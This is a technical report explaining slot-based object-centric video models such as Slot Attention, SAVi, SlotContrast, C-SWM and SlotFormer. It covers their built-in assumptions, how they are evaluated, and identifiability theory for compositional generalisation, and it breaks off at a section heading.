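# Object slots in video models: what they add to compositional generalisation and what their built-in assumptions cost

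## Objects, latent codes and generalising to new combinations

A video model is a neural network that takes in the frames of a video and predicts what comes next, or answers questions about the scene. Most such models first compress each frame into a much shorter list of numbers, then use that list to make predictions. In a slot model, the encoder (the part that compresses the frame) sorts the frame's contents into a small, fixed set of vectors called slots, ideally with one object per slot. Researchers also call these models "object-centric" or "slotted". Advocates expect that a model with a separate description of each object will reason better about objects and handle combinations absent from its training data. Other researchers have found that models without slots often predict object motion just as well, and that the assumptions behind slots can cause a model to lose information.

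### From pixels to a latent code

A short video might show a red cube sliding across a table and striking a blue ball. A computer stores each frame as a grid of pixels, about 150,000 numbers for a colour image 224 pixels square, and none of those numbers stands for the cube. An encoder e maps the frame xₜ at time t to a shorter code, zₜ = e(xₜ). Researchers call the code latent because training, rather than a person, determines what its numbers mean. A decoder g maps the code back to an image, g(zₜ).

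Training adjusts the networks to lower a loss, a single number that measures error. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input. Its loss is ‖xₜ − g(zₜ)‖², the squared difference between the frame and its reconstruction. The code has far fewer numbers than the frame, so the loss falls only if the code keeps what the decoder needs to redraw the scene, such as the cube's position and colour and the ball's position. The loss has no term for objects, so a stretch of table can count for more than the ball because it covers more pixels.

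Dynamics prediction means predicting the next states of a scene from its past states, and from actions where there are any. It needs one more network. In the notation of Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, a dynamics module d takes the current code and any action aₜ (a push from a robot arm, say) and outputs a guess at the next code, ẑₜ₊₁ = d(zₜ, aₜ). The loss for their autoencoding version is

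‖xₜ₊₁ − g(ẑₜ₊₁)‖² + ‖zₜ₊₁ − ẑₜ₊₁‖²

which penalises both a wrong next image and a wrong next code. A single frame does not show how fast the cube is moving, so many models give d several past codes.

Some models drop the decoder and compare only codes. This saves the work of generating pixels, but the encoder can then make the next code perfectly predictable by mapping every frame to the same vector. A contrastive loss discourages this. It keeps the term that pulls the prediction towards the true next code and adds max(0, λ − ‖z⁻ − ẑₜ₊₁‖²), where z⁻ is the code of some other frame. The added term is positive whenever the squared distance between the prediction and that wrong code is less than λ. Another remedy is to build the code on frozen pretrained features, which are the outputs of a large vision model, such as DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed.

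### One vector, many patches or a few slots

The simplest code for the cube and the ball is one global vector, a single list of numbers for the whole frame. Its structure doesn't reserve any of these numbers, or units, for the cube. Training may produce a distributed code, in which overlapping sets of units encode several objects. One unit might then change a little when the cube moves and a lot when the ball does.

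A grid of patch tokens keeps more of the picture's layout than a global vector does. The encoder cuts the frame into squares and outputs one vector per square, whatever objects lie in it. In the experiments in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026), DINOv2 outputs 256 tokens of 384 numbers each. The cube might cover twenty of those squares, and at the moment of impact one square can contain both a corner of the cube and the edge of the ball. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) states the slot advocates' complaint that information about an object is scattered across patches, and that every predictor built on top has to recover the object for itself. Global vectors and patch grids both come from what this report calls unstructured encoders, which have no separate place for each object.

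In a slot code for the same frame, one vector would describe the cube, another the ball and another the table, with the spare slots empty or holding parts of the background. Kapl and colleagues use seven slots of 256 numbers each, or 1,792 numbers in all, about one fifty-fifth of the 98,304 in the patch grid. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the mechanism that most current slot models use to fill their slots. Its slots share one format and have no fixed order, so any slot can hold any object. A predictor can therefore apply the same rule to every slot and use what it learns about a moving cube to predict a moving ball.

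### The binding problem

Slots address an older problem in neural networks. Suppose a code has one unit each for "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball". A red cube on its own switches on two units, which is unambiguous. But a frame with a red cube and a blue ball switches on all four, and so does a frame with a blue cube and a red ball, so the code doesn't record which colour goes with which shape.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple and a green pear, and trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work in 1961. They split the wider problem into segregation (dividing the input into entities), representation (keeping each entity's properties together and separate from those of other entities) and composition (using the entities to make new inferences, such as where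 a ball will go). They argue that an ordinary network fixes how information flows through it during training and cannot regroup that information for a new scene. They regard this as the root cause of neural networks' failure to generalise as people do.

The ambiguity in the four-unit example is so severe because the units don't encode position. A network could avoid it with a dedicated unit for "red cube", but it would then need a unit and training examples for every pairing. It could also tie properties to positions, which a patch grid roughly does, since "red" and "cube" appear in the same squares. The catastrophe therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model needs slots. But slots have an advantage over a grid when the cube slides to the right, because a good slot model keeps the cube's description in the same vector, while in a grid the description moves to different squares.

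### What counts as a new combination

A model shows compositional generalisation when it behaves correctly on new combinations of parts or properties that each appeared in training. Researchers use the term for at least three different tests.

One test rearranges known objects. For example, a model trained on videos of a particular red cube and blue ball might have to predict what happens when the ball comes in from the left at a new speed. Saanum and colleagues mainly mean this kind of generalisation when they write of objects in "novel constellations and combinations", and they score predictions on unseen trajectories. The encoder has already been trained on every object, so the test mainly measures how well the predictor generalises.

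Recombining known properties is a harder test for the encoder. In an example from Kapl and colleagues, a model trains only on red cubes and blue spheres and must then handle blue cubes. The model can fail earlier here, at the encoding stage, because an encoder trained on cubes only in red may have no sensible code for a blue one.

The remaining test adds objects. Locatello and colleagues trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then tested with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten. They could add slots because the model draws every slot's starting value at random from the same distribution. A model with a single global vector has to encode the extra objects in a vector of the same length. According to Kapl and colleagues, most evaluations of slot models have varied only the number of objects, although the usual argument for slots is about compositionality in general. A good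 result on one of the three tests is only weak evidence about the other two.

Models need to generalise to new combinations of objects and properties because no realistic dataset covers them all. One of the simulated worlds in Kapl and colleagues' study has 8 shapes, 8 surface materials (red leather, rusty metal and so on) and 3 sizes. These 19 property values combine to make 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 distinct objects. There are about 64 billion ways to choose six different objects from the 192, even ignoring their positions, but the training set has only 40,000 images. Real scenes have many more than three properties.

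Training data alone cannot determine what happens in kinds of scene it doesn't cover. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove that two different accounts of a world can give the same predictions for every kind of scene in the training data but different predictions for a new one. In their traffic example, a car brakes under one rule if any signal controlling it shows "walk" to pedestrians, and under the other if an odd number of them do. The rules are identical when each car is controlled by at most one signal. But if two signals both show "walk", nobody is crossing, and the driver does the wrong thing one time in five, the chance of braking is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. Choosing between the rules therefore requires something besides the data. One candidate is an architectural prior, such as slots, which is an assumption about the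 world built into a model's structure instead of learned from data.

### Rollouts and test beds

A rollout is a prediction over many steps in which the model's own outputs become its next inputs. The model predicts the next code from the codes of the first few frames, adds it to the history and repeats. Errors compound over these steps. For example, if the model puts the cube slightly too far to one side at the moment of contact, the ball leaves at the wrong angle, and the error carries into every later frame. A world model is a dynamics predictor used in this way to reason about future events or to plan them.

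The same few test beds recur throughout the literature, most of them simulated because a simulator knows where every object is:

- CLEVRER, from Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, has 20,000 five-second videos of objects colliding on a tabletop, in 3 shapes, 2 materials and 8 colours. Its questions ask what is there, what caused an event, what will happen next and what would have happened without some object.
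- OBJ3D is simpler. A sphere rolls in from the front and hits objects at rest. Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), in *SlotFormer*, use both OBJ3D and CLEVRER to test rollouts of slots.
- Physion, from Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Physion*, covers eight kinds of event, among them toppling dominoes, rolling and draping cloth. The task is to predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one. Half the test scenes end in contact, so guessing scores 50%.
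- MOVi is a family of five video datasets, A to E, that *Kubric* (2022) introduced. MOVi-A has plain geometric shapes, MOVi-C has scanned household objects against real backgrounds, and MOVi-E has up to 23 objects and a moving camera.
- Push-T is a robot task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position.

### Measures

Slot quality is how cleanly and consistently slots match real objects. Researchers score it by comparing each slot's mask, the region of the frame that the slot accounts for, with the true object masks. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, a 2022 paper on slots built on pretrained features, reports the two usual measures.

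FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, measures how well the predicted masks group foreground pixels as the true masks do, corrected for chance agreement. A perfect match scores 100%. Mean best overlap, or mBO, pairs each true mask with the predicted mask that overlaps it most, then averages the overlaps, measured as shared area divided by combined area. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) distinguishes single-frame and whole-video versions of these metrics. The video versions also penalise a slot that drifts from the cube to the ball.

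FG-ARI can mislead because it ignores the background, so a mask that spills far beyond its object is not penalised. In Wu and colleagues' CLEVRER rollouts, a rival model scored slightly higher than theirs on FG-ARI (64.3% against 63.0%), but its masks were blurry and scored only 18.3% on an overlap measure, against 29.8% for theirs. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) adds that the score favours large objects and can reward splitting a scene into too many or too few pieces. FG-ARI does still show when a model fails outright, as in the *Kubric* tests, where the slot model SAVi fell from 82.0% on MOVi-A to 2.7% on MOVi-E.

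The common measure for predicted images is LPIPS, which compares two pictures using the internal features of a trained vision network. Lower scores are better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) showed that these features track human judgements of similarity much better than older pixel-based formulas. However, a sharp picture can score well even when the ball is in the wrong place.

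Planning success rate is closer to what a robot's owner cares about. On Push-T, *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) searches for the action sequence whose predicted final latent code is nearest the goal's code, and replans as new frames arrive. An attempt succeeds if the true state of the scene ends within a threshold distance of the goal. Because this distance is not measured in the latent code, success rates are comparable across models with quite different codes.

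### Three views

On one view, reliable generalisation requires slots or something very like them. Greff and colleagues argue for this from binding. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, is more guarded, saying that separate object codes "should, in principle" allow systematic generalisation, but that how far they do so was still poorly understood. Bear and colleagues' early results on Physion gave this view some support, as models with object-centric codes generally beat those without, though they fell far short of people.

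Another view is that a network can learn object structure without a separate slot for each object. The main evidence for this here comes from Saanum and colleagues, whose unstructured models matched or beat slot models at predicting motion.

The third view is that the benefit of slots depends on the data, the training objective and the quality of the slots. Kapl and colleagues find an advantage for slots when data, diversity or computing power is scarce. Nam and colleagues report that slots alone are not enough for accurate long-range prediction and that a weak slot encoder limits everything built on it.

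These views predict different results when a slot model and an unstructured model are given the same data, pretrained features, predictor and computing budget, then tested on combinations kept out of training. If slots are necessary, the unstructured model should keep doing worse however much data it gets. If networks can learn object structure unaided, the gap should close as the data grow. If the benefit of slots is conditional, the gap should widen, vanish or reverse depending on the diversity of the data, the loss and the slot encoder.

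## How slot models encode video and predict motion

Most slot models for video work in three stages. A vision network turns each frame into a grid of feature vectors, a grouping module sorts those vectors into slots, and a predictor estimates the slots of later frames from those of earlier ones. During training, most also use a decoder, which turns the slots back into an image or the original features. An unstructured model can have the same vision network and nearly the same predictor. A slot model differs in making six assumptions about objects, which its designers build into the grouping module, the decoder and the predictor.

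### Slot Attention on a single frame

The usual grouping module is Slot Attention. Locatello and colleagues apply it to a set of feature vectors xᵢ, one for each position i on a grid over the image. These vectors come from a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. They add a position encoding to each vector because the module otherwise treats the vectors as an unordered set. Many later models instead use the patch tokens of a large pretrained network. Below, "patch" refers to both kinds of vector.

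The designer chooses the number of slots, K, before training. This builds in the assumption that the number is fixed, so a scene gets K slots whether it contains two objects or ten. K can change between training and testing, but the module has no step that counts objects. Locatello and colleagues suggest setting K to a rough upper bound on the number of objects. When they trained with eleven slots on scenes that needed only seven, object discovery got slightly worse.

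The module draws each slot sⱼ's starting value at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution whose mean and spread it learns in training. The randomness matters because two slots with the same starting value would go through identical calculations and stay identical.

The module then scores every patch against every slot. Three learned linear maps, k, q and v, convert patches and slots into vectors of a common length D, and the score is a scaled dot product:

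Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

The dot product is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by √D stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have many dimensions.

Next, a softmax across the slots converts the scores for each patch into shares:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where l runs over the slots

The shares of each patch add up to one across the slots, so a larger share for one slot means smaller shares for the rest. Researchers call this competition between slots. Ordinary attention instead normalises each slot's weights to add up to one over the patches, regardless of the other slots. Several slots could then describe the red cube while none described the blue ball. Locatello and colleagues found that this version did much worse.

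The softmax across slots introduces the assumption that each pixel belongs mainly to one slot. It favours this outcome but does not guarantee it, since two slots can still split a patch evenly.

Each slot now needs a summary of its patches. The module rescales the shares so that each slot's weights over the patches add up to one, then takes a weighted average:

Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₘ Aₘⱼ, where m runs over the patches

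uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ)

A plain weighted sum would give a cube that covers twenty patches a much larger update than a ball that covers five. The average keeps both updates on the same scale, and Locatello and colleagues found that it made training more stable.

Finally, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that controls how much of an old value to keep, combines each slot with its summary:

sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

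Another small network can refine the result. The module then returns to the scoring step with the new slots. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training, and more rounds at test time generally improved their results, especially in scenes with more objects than those in training.

All the slots start from the same distribution and go through the same maps and the same GRU, so they are interchangeable. Swapping their starting values swaps the finished slots in the same way and changes nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance. What the network learns from a cube in one slot therefore applies to a cube in any other. To test the whole mechanism, Locatello and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network that filled a fixed, ordered list of slots. On scenes of up to six simple objects, the score for matching the true foreground objects fell from 98.8% to 60.4%.

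### A case with two slots and two patches

Suppose patch 1 lies on the red cube and patch 2 on the blue ball. After the slots are randomly initialised, patch 1 scores 2 with slot 1 and 0 with slot 2, while patch 2 scores 0 with slot 1 and 1 with slot 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, slot 1's share of patch 1 is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. The other shares are calculated in the same way.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
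|---|---|---|
| Score for patch 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Score for patch 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of patch 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Share of patch 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Sum of shares | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Weight on patch 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Weight on patch 2 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

The shares add up to one across each row, and the weights add up to one down each column. For example, slot 1's weight on patch 1 is 0.88 / 1.15, or 0.77.

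Let v(x₁) be (1, 0), standing for "red", and v(x₂) be (0, 1), standing for "blue". The weighted averages are then

u₁ = 0.77 × (1, 0) + 0.23 × (0, 1) = (0.77, 0.23)

u₂ = 0.14 × (1, 0) + 0.86 × (0, 1) = (0.14, 0.86)

After one round, slot 1 is mostly red and slot 2 mostly blue, but each still contains some of the other object. In a trained model, the updated slots match their own patches better, so the next scores are further apart. If the scores became (4, 0) and (0, 3), the weighted averages would be about (0.95, 0.05) and (0.02, 0.98). Locatello and colleagues saw this pattern in computer-generated scenes, where some slots still covered parts of several objects after the first round, but most covered just one after the second.

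Without the GRU and its other learned parts, Slot Attention becomes a version of soft k-means, a standard clustering method that shares data points among cluster centres, moves each centre to the weighted average of its points, and repeats. This version scored 75.5% on the simple scenes where the full module scored 98.8%. Most of the grouping therefore comes from the clustering, and the learned parts make it much more accurate.

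### Rendering each slot separately

Slot Attention contains no definition of an object. Locatello and colleagues point out that the same steps could group patches by colour or by region, and that the training task determines which grouping the model learns. For object discovery, the task is to reconstruct the image from the slots, and the decoder's structure strongly affects the result.

Their decoder handles one slot at a time. It copies the slot's vector to every position on a grid, adds an encoding of each position, and passes the grid through a convolutional network with the same weights for every slot. For slot j, this network outputs a full-size colour image yⱼ and an unnormalised mask. A softmax across the slots turns the masks into blending weights mⱼ that add up to one at each pixel, and the reconstruction is

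ŷ = Σⱼ mⱼ ⊙ yⱼ

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. At a pixel just inside the cube's edge, the unnormalised mask values might be 3 for the cube's slot, 1 for the table's and 0 for the ball's. The softmax gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the final colour is mostly the one that the decoder produced from the cube's slot. The masks that researchers compare with true object masks usually come from this blending step.

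The blending softmax applies the one-main-owner assumption a second time, to pixels. The decoder also assumes that objects can be rendered independently, since it draws the cube without access to the ball's slot. The two renderings interact only through the blending weights. If the cube casts a shadow on the table, either the cube's slot has to encode the shadow as part of the cube, or the table's slot has to encode it as a dark shape.

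These restrictions encourage the model to put each object in a single slot. One vector can describe a red cube's colour, outline and position. If the cube were split between two slots, both would need to encode its colour, and their masks would have to meet where the image has no visible edge. A decoder with free access to all the slots could reconstruct the image even if information about each object were scattered across them.

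The background has no special status. In most training runs on simple scenes, Slot Attention spread a plain background evenly over all the slots. In one experiment with eleven slots, only one of five runs gave the background a slot of its own. Real models therefore often fail to produce the tidy division into a cube slot, a ball slot and a table slot.

### Carrying slots from frame to frame

If Slot Attention is applied to each frame separately, the slots start from new random values each time, so the cube might be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) traces this problem to permutation equivariance, meaning that the slots are interchangeable, so a video model needs some extra mechanism to keep each object in the same slot.

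Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, supplied one in a model called SAVi, short for Slot Attention for Video. SAVi alternates between correcting its slots and predicting the next ones:

Ŝₜ = correct(Sₜ, hₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = predict(Ŝₜ)

Here hₜ is the grid of features from frame t, and Sₜ is the set of slots that SAVi predicts for that frame before processing it. The corrector is Slot Attention, with Sₜ in place of the random starting values. The predictor is a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each vector using weighted averages of all the vectors in its input, so the ball's next slot can depend on the cube's. Because the corrector starts the next frame from the predicted slots, a slot 2 that holds the cube starts close to the cube's description and tends to match the cube's patches again.

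SAVi thus assumes that identity persists, with one slot following one object through the video. Kipf and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption on CATER, a dataset of simple moving shapes, with FG-ARI computed over whole videos. Slot Attention applied frame by frame scored 7.3%, and SAVi scored 92.8%.

SAVi's slots can start the first frame with random values, learned values, or values computed from hints such as each object's centre. Its decoder renders each slot separately, as before. SAVi is trained to predict either the frame or its optical flow, a map of how each pixel moves between frames. Flow helps with grouping because the parts of a rigid object tend to move together. For scenes with realistic textures, Kipf and colleagues relied on both flow and first-frame hints.

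SAVi's predictor only has to predict one frame ahead, because the corrector adjusts the slots as soon as the next frame arrives. A rollout has no new frames to correct against, so long-range forecasting usually needs a separate predictor.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Early slot models worked well when colour distinguished the objects, but poorly on realistic images. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) attributes this to the pixel loss. A model can quickly reduce pixel error by getting the colours roughly right, without finding the objects. On a patterned mug, for instance, neighbouring pixels can differ more in colour from each other than from the wall behind.

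The paper's model, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network called DINO. These features tend to be similar across an object even when its colours vary. A frozen copy of DINO turns the image into patch features h, Slot Attention groups them into slots, and the decoder reconstructs them as y. The loss is ‖y − h‖². When DINO's weights were also trained, the slots did not focus on objects. The choice of DINO mattered less, since features from three other self-supervised methods also worked reasonably well.

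DINOSAUR has two decoders. The simpler one applies the earlier method to patches instead of pixels. It copies each slot to every patch position, computes a feature vector and a mask value for each copy, and blends the slots' outputs with a softmax. The other is a transformer that generates the patch features one after another, using all the slots and the features generated so far, so it does not assume that slots are rendered independently. DINOSAUR uses the transformer for its main results on real photographs, but recommends trying the simpler decoder first on a new dataset because the transformer takes more tuning.

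Such a model reconstructs features, so it does not output images. *SlotDiT* (2026), which extends DINOSAUR to video, adds a convolutional decoder that converts the reconstructed features into frames.

DINOSAUR was designed for single images, and its loss makes no use of motion. VideoSAUR, which Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2023), in *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities*, introduced, carries slots from frame to frame and adds a loss based on where patches go. For each patch i in the current frame, the method measures the cosine similarity aᵢⱼ between its features and those of every patch j in a frame some steps later. It discards negative similarities and converts the rest into probabilities:

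Pᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₙ exp(aᵢₙ / τ)

The decoder has to predict these probabilities from the current slots, and the loss is the cross-entropy between its predictions and P. The temperature τ controls how concentrated P is on the most similar patches. Suppose a patch has similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 with two later patches. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the task is close to tracking the patch. With τ = 1, they are about 0.60 and 0.40, so the model also has to predict which other patches look similar to it. Zadaianchuk and colleagues got their best results by balancing the two. On real videos, they also kept DINOSAUR's reconstruction loss.

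VideoSAUR's decoder mixes the slots for each output position and decodes the mixture once, instead of decoding every slot at every position. This saves computation but weakens the pressure for each slot to represent one object. With the reconstruction loss alone, the model found no objects in some training runs. The motion-based loss prevented these failures. This result supports the idea that decoding slots separately helps produce object slots, and shows that a harder training task can partly replace separate decoding.

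In SAVi and VideoSAUR, identity persists only because each slot starts from its predecessor. SlotContrast, the method in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, adds a loss that rewards persistence directly. For slot i the loss is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(sⁱₜ₋₁, sⁱₜ) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(sⁱₜ₋₁, s′) / τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and s′ runs over the other slots in the training batch, including those from other videos. The loss falls when a slot resembles its own earlier value and differs from everything else. A feature-reconstruction loss is still necessary, because slots could otherwise be stable and distinct without describing the scene.

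The slots from other videos are important because a model that compares only slots from the same video can reduce the loss by giving them very different starting values, whatever the video shows. Every video in the batch has the same starting values, so this doesn't work when the comparison covers the whole batch. On MOVi-C, the whole-video FG-ARI was 49.7% with reconstruction alone, 54.8% with comparisons within each video and 69.3% with comparisons across the batch. SlotContrast separated objects better than VideoSAUR on this dataset, but its masks were less precise, with an mBO of 32.7% against 38.9%.

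SlotContrast also replaces random starting values with a learned vector for each slot, which raised the MOVi-C score from 62.9% to 69.3%. The slots still share the same update rules, but they are less interchangeable because each has its own starting point. Users also can't add slots at test time by drawing extra random values.

Stable slots make later stages simpler. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) built a world model on SlotContrast instead of VideoSAUR, which earlier work had used. This removed the need for Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between two sets, here the slots of different frames.

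### C-SWM: a graph network with a contrastive loss

*Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019) introduced C-SWM, which predates Slot Attention. C-SWM learns to predict the effects of actions with a contrastive loss rather than by reconstructing images, because a pixel loss can neglect small objects such as a bullet in an Atari game.

The encoder is a convolutional network whose last layer outputs K feature maps, one per slot. A second network, with the same weights for every map, converts map k into a short vector zᵏ. Slot k always comes from map k, so the slots are not interchangeable at this stage, and the encoder cannot separate two identical objects.

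The predictor is a graph network that treats each slot as a node and connects every pair. An edge network f_edge first computes a vector for each pair of slots. A node network f_node then combines slot j's vector, any action aʲ on that object, and the sum of its edge vectors:

eⁱʲ = f_edge(zⁱ, zʲ)

Δzʲ = f_node(zʲ, aʲ, Σᵢ≠ⱼ eⁱʲ)

The node network outputs a change in slot j, so the predicted next value is zʲ + Δzʲ. In one test world, an agent pushes blocks around a grid, and a block does not move if another occupies the target square. The edge vectors carry the information about the neighbour that the node network needs to predict that the block will stay still.

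C-SWM applies the same f_node to every object and the same f_edge to every pair, so it assumes that all objects follow one transition rule. The rule can still give different predictions for heavy and light objects, but only if the slots encode weight or something that correlates with it.

The contrastive loss is a variant of the one described earlier. The term H is the average squared distance, over the slots, between the predicted and the true next values. The term H̃ is the average squared distance between the true next values and the slots of a randomly chosen other state. The loss is

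H + max(0, γ − H̃)

with γ = 1. Suppose the predictions for the cube and the ball miss by squared distances of 0.01 and 0.09, so H = 0.05. If the random state is at an average squared distance of 0.6, the second term is 0.4 and the loss is 0.45. Beyond a distance of 1, the second term disappears.

C-SWM has no decoder, so it makes no assumption about how objects look when rendered, and its feature maps don't have to divide up the pixels. Its designers acknowledge that it could also store the same information in every slot and ignore the interactions, which would make it an unstructured model. On the grid worlds, however, it learned separate objects and predicted their movements almost perfectly.

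C-SWM predicts a single outcome from the current state alone. *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021) describes C-SWM's intended setting as fully observable, meaning that the input shows everything relevant. A single frame does not show velocity, which matters in the Atari games and a physics simulation, so the original experiments used pairs of consecutive frames as input for these.

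### SlotFormer: a transformer over past slots

SlotFormer, by Wu and colleagues, bases its predictions on several past frames. They first train a slot encoder, usually SAVi, on videos from the target dataset, then freeze it while they train the predictor. For OBJ3D, the predictor receives six slots from each of six frames, or 36 vectors, whereas a 256-token patch grid would give it 1,536 over the same frames.

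A transformer has no built-in representation of input order, so SlotFormer adds a time encoding to each slot. All the slots in a frame get the same encoding, which marks the frame they come from but leaves them interchangeable within it. Wu and colleagues also tried giving every slot its own position code, which made results slightly worse on both datasets. Image quality on OBJ3D barely changed, with LPIPS rising from 0.080 to 0.082. On Physion, the gain in accuracy from using rollouts fell from 1.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

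The transformer compares all 36 vectors with one another, so a prediction for the ball can use the ball's past positions and the cube's approach. SlotFormer takes the six outputs that correspond to the latest frame and converts them into the next slots. A shortcut connection adds each current slot to its own prediction, so the transformer only has to compute the change, as in C-SWM. The connection also keeps the slots in order, because the prediction for slot 2 is an adjusted version of slot 2. The transformer applies the same weights to every slot, so the model again uses one rule for all objects.

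During a rollout, the predicted slots replace those of the oldest frame in the input. SlotFormer's loss covers all the predicted steps and has two parts:

L = L_S + λ L_I

The slot loss L_S is the average squared distance between each predicted slot and the slot with the same index that the encoder extracts from the real future frame. The loss doesn't match slots by object, so if the encoder swapped the cube and the ball between frames, it would penalise a correct prediction. SlotFormer therefore depends on its encoder to keep each object in the same slot. SAVi didn't always do this on CLEVRER, where objects enter partway through, and Wu and colleagues had to add noise to the carried-over slots to stop two spare slots from representing the same new object.

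The image loss L_I is the squared difference between the real frames and the frames that the encoder's original decoder produces from the predicted slots. According to Wu and colleagues, this loss helps objects keep their colour and shape but has little effect on their motion. They set its weight λ to 1 on OBJ3D and CLEVRER. They left the loss out on Physion because the decoder of STEVE, the encoder they used there, needed too much memory.

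Wu and colleagues train SlotFormer on its own predictions, feeding each one back in during a ten-step rollout. This exposes the model during training to the kind of errors it will make at test time. The more common method, teacher forcing, supplies the true slots at every training step. Switching to teacher forcing worsened LPIPS on OBJ3D from 0.080 to 0.106 and reduced the gain on Physion from 1.9 points to 0.2.

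Later models keep most of this design but change parts of it. For robot planning, *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) converts each action into a vector and adds it to the slots, whereas C-SWM assigns a separate action to each object. *Slot-MPC* uses Hungarian matching to compare predicted slots with those of a goal image, because the two sets may be in different orders. *Slot-JEPA* keeps the contents of its slots fixed during a prediction and forecasts only their masks.

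Training the encoder first prevents prediction errors from improving the slots. *GOLeWM* (2026) instead trains a Slot Attention encoder and an action-conditioned predictor together from pixels, without reconstruction or pretrained features. It predicts both the slots and a single global vector for the whole frame. Removing the global prediction sharply reduced planning success on Push-T, so slot predictions alone were not a sufficient training signal in this model.

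### The six assumptions

Few models make all six assumptions in full. The table gives the component that imposes each one.

| Assumption | Component that imposes it |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of slots | The slot initialisation, where the designer sets K |
| Interchangeable slots | The shared starting distribution and update weights in Slot Attention; the shared time encoding in SlotFormer |
| Each pixel owned mainly by one slot | The softmax across slots, in Slot Attention and in the decoder's masks |
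| Objects rendered independently | The decoder that processes one slot at a time |
| Identity that persists | The use of each frame's slots to start the next in SAVi; the contrastive loss in SlotContrast; the slot-by-slot loss and shortcut connection in SlotFormer |
| One transition rule shared by all objects | The shared edge and node networks in C-SWM; the shared transformer weights in SlotFormer |

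## The case for slots in theory: when separate codes generalise

Slot models assume that each pixel belongs mainly to one object and that objects are rendered independently. A mathematical argument for slots also relies on these assumptions. It shows that, under certain conditions, a model with separate object codes and a suitable decoder must handle combinations of objects absent from its training data. The proofs concern single images, and a parallel argument covers motion.

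### Recovering objects from images

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a model has found the objects. Suppose z, the true description of a scene, gives the positions of a cube and a ball, and a process f renders it as the image x = f(z). A model could store the sum of the two positions in one slot and the difference in the other. This code contains the same information as z, so a decoder can recover the positions from it and reconstruct every image perfectly. A description is identifiable if the data and the model's built-in restrictions rule out such alternatives.

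*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves an identifiability result for object codes learned without labels. It describes a scene by K vectors z₁, …, z_K, one per object, and makes two assumptions about f.

Compositionality, in their narrow sense, means that each pixel depends on at most one object's vector. In symbols, if ∂fₙ/∂z_k ≠ 0 for pixel n, then ∂fₙ/∂z_j = 0 for every other object j. A pixel can depend on different objects in different scenes, so objects can move.

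Irreducibility means that an object's pixels cannot be split into two groups that carry unrelated information. The test uses the rank of a matrix of derivatives, which counts the independent ways a group of pixels can change. If a cube can only move sideways and change brightness, its left and right halves each have rank 2. The whole cube also has rank 2 rather than 4, because both halves depend on the same two quantities. The cube and a ball that changes independently in two ways would have rank 4 together, so the pair does not count as one object.

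Suppose f is smooth and invertible and has both properties. If the encoder is also smooth and invertible, and its inverse, the decoder, is compositional, then by the theorem each slot contains all the information about exactly one object and none about the others. The order of the slots and the way the numbers in each slot encode its object remain arbitrary.

The proof relies on the learned code having exactly as many numbers as the true one. Suppose one slot controls pixels of both the cube and the ball. If it held everything needed to draw both objects, the remaining slots would have too little capacity for the rest of the scene. So another slot must hold some of that information, but then a pixel depends on two slots, which violates compositionality.

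The theorem requires every combination of object states to be possible in training, which leaves no new combinations to generalise to. It does allow objects to be statistically dependent, as when cups usually appear with tables.

To test the theory, Brady and colleagues measured how far decoders depart from compositionality. For each pixel and each pair of slots, they multiplied the pixel's sensitivities to the two slots, then added up the products. Small networks trained on synthetic data tended to have well-separated slots when both this measure and reconstruction error were low. Slot Attention and two other image models showed a similar trend on pictures of simple shapes. But these models used 16 numbers per slot for objects with only five properties, and their slots also contained some information about other objects.

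### Nineteen scenes out of a hundred

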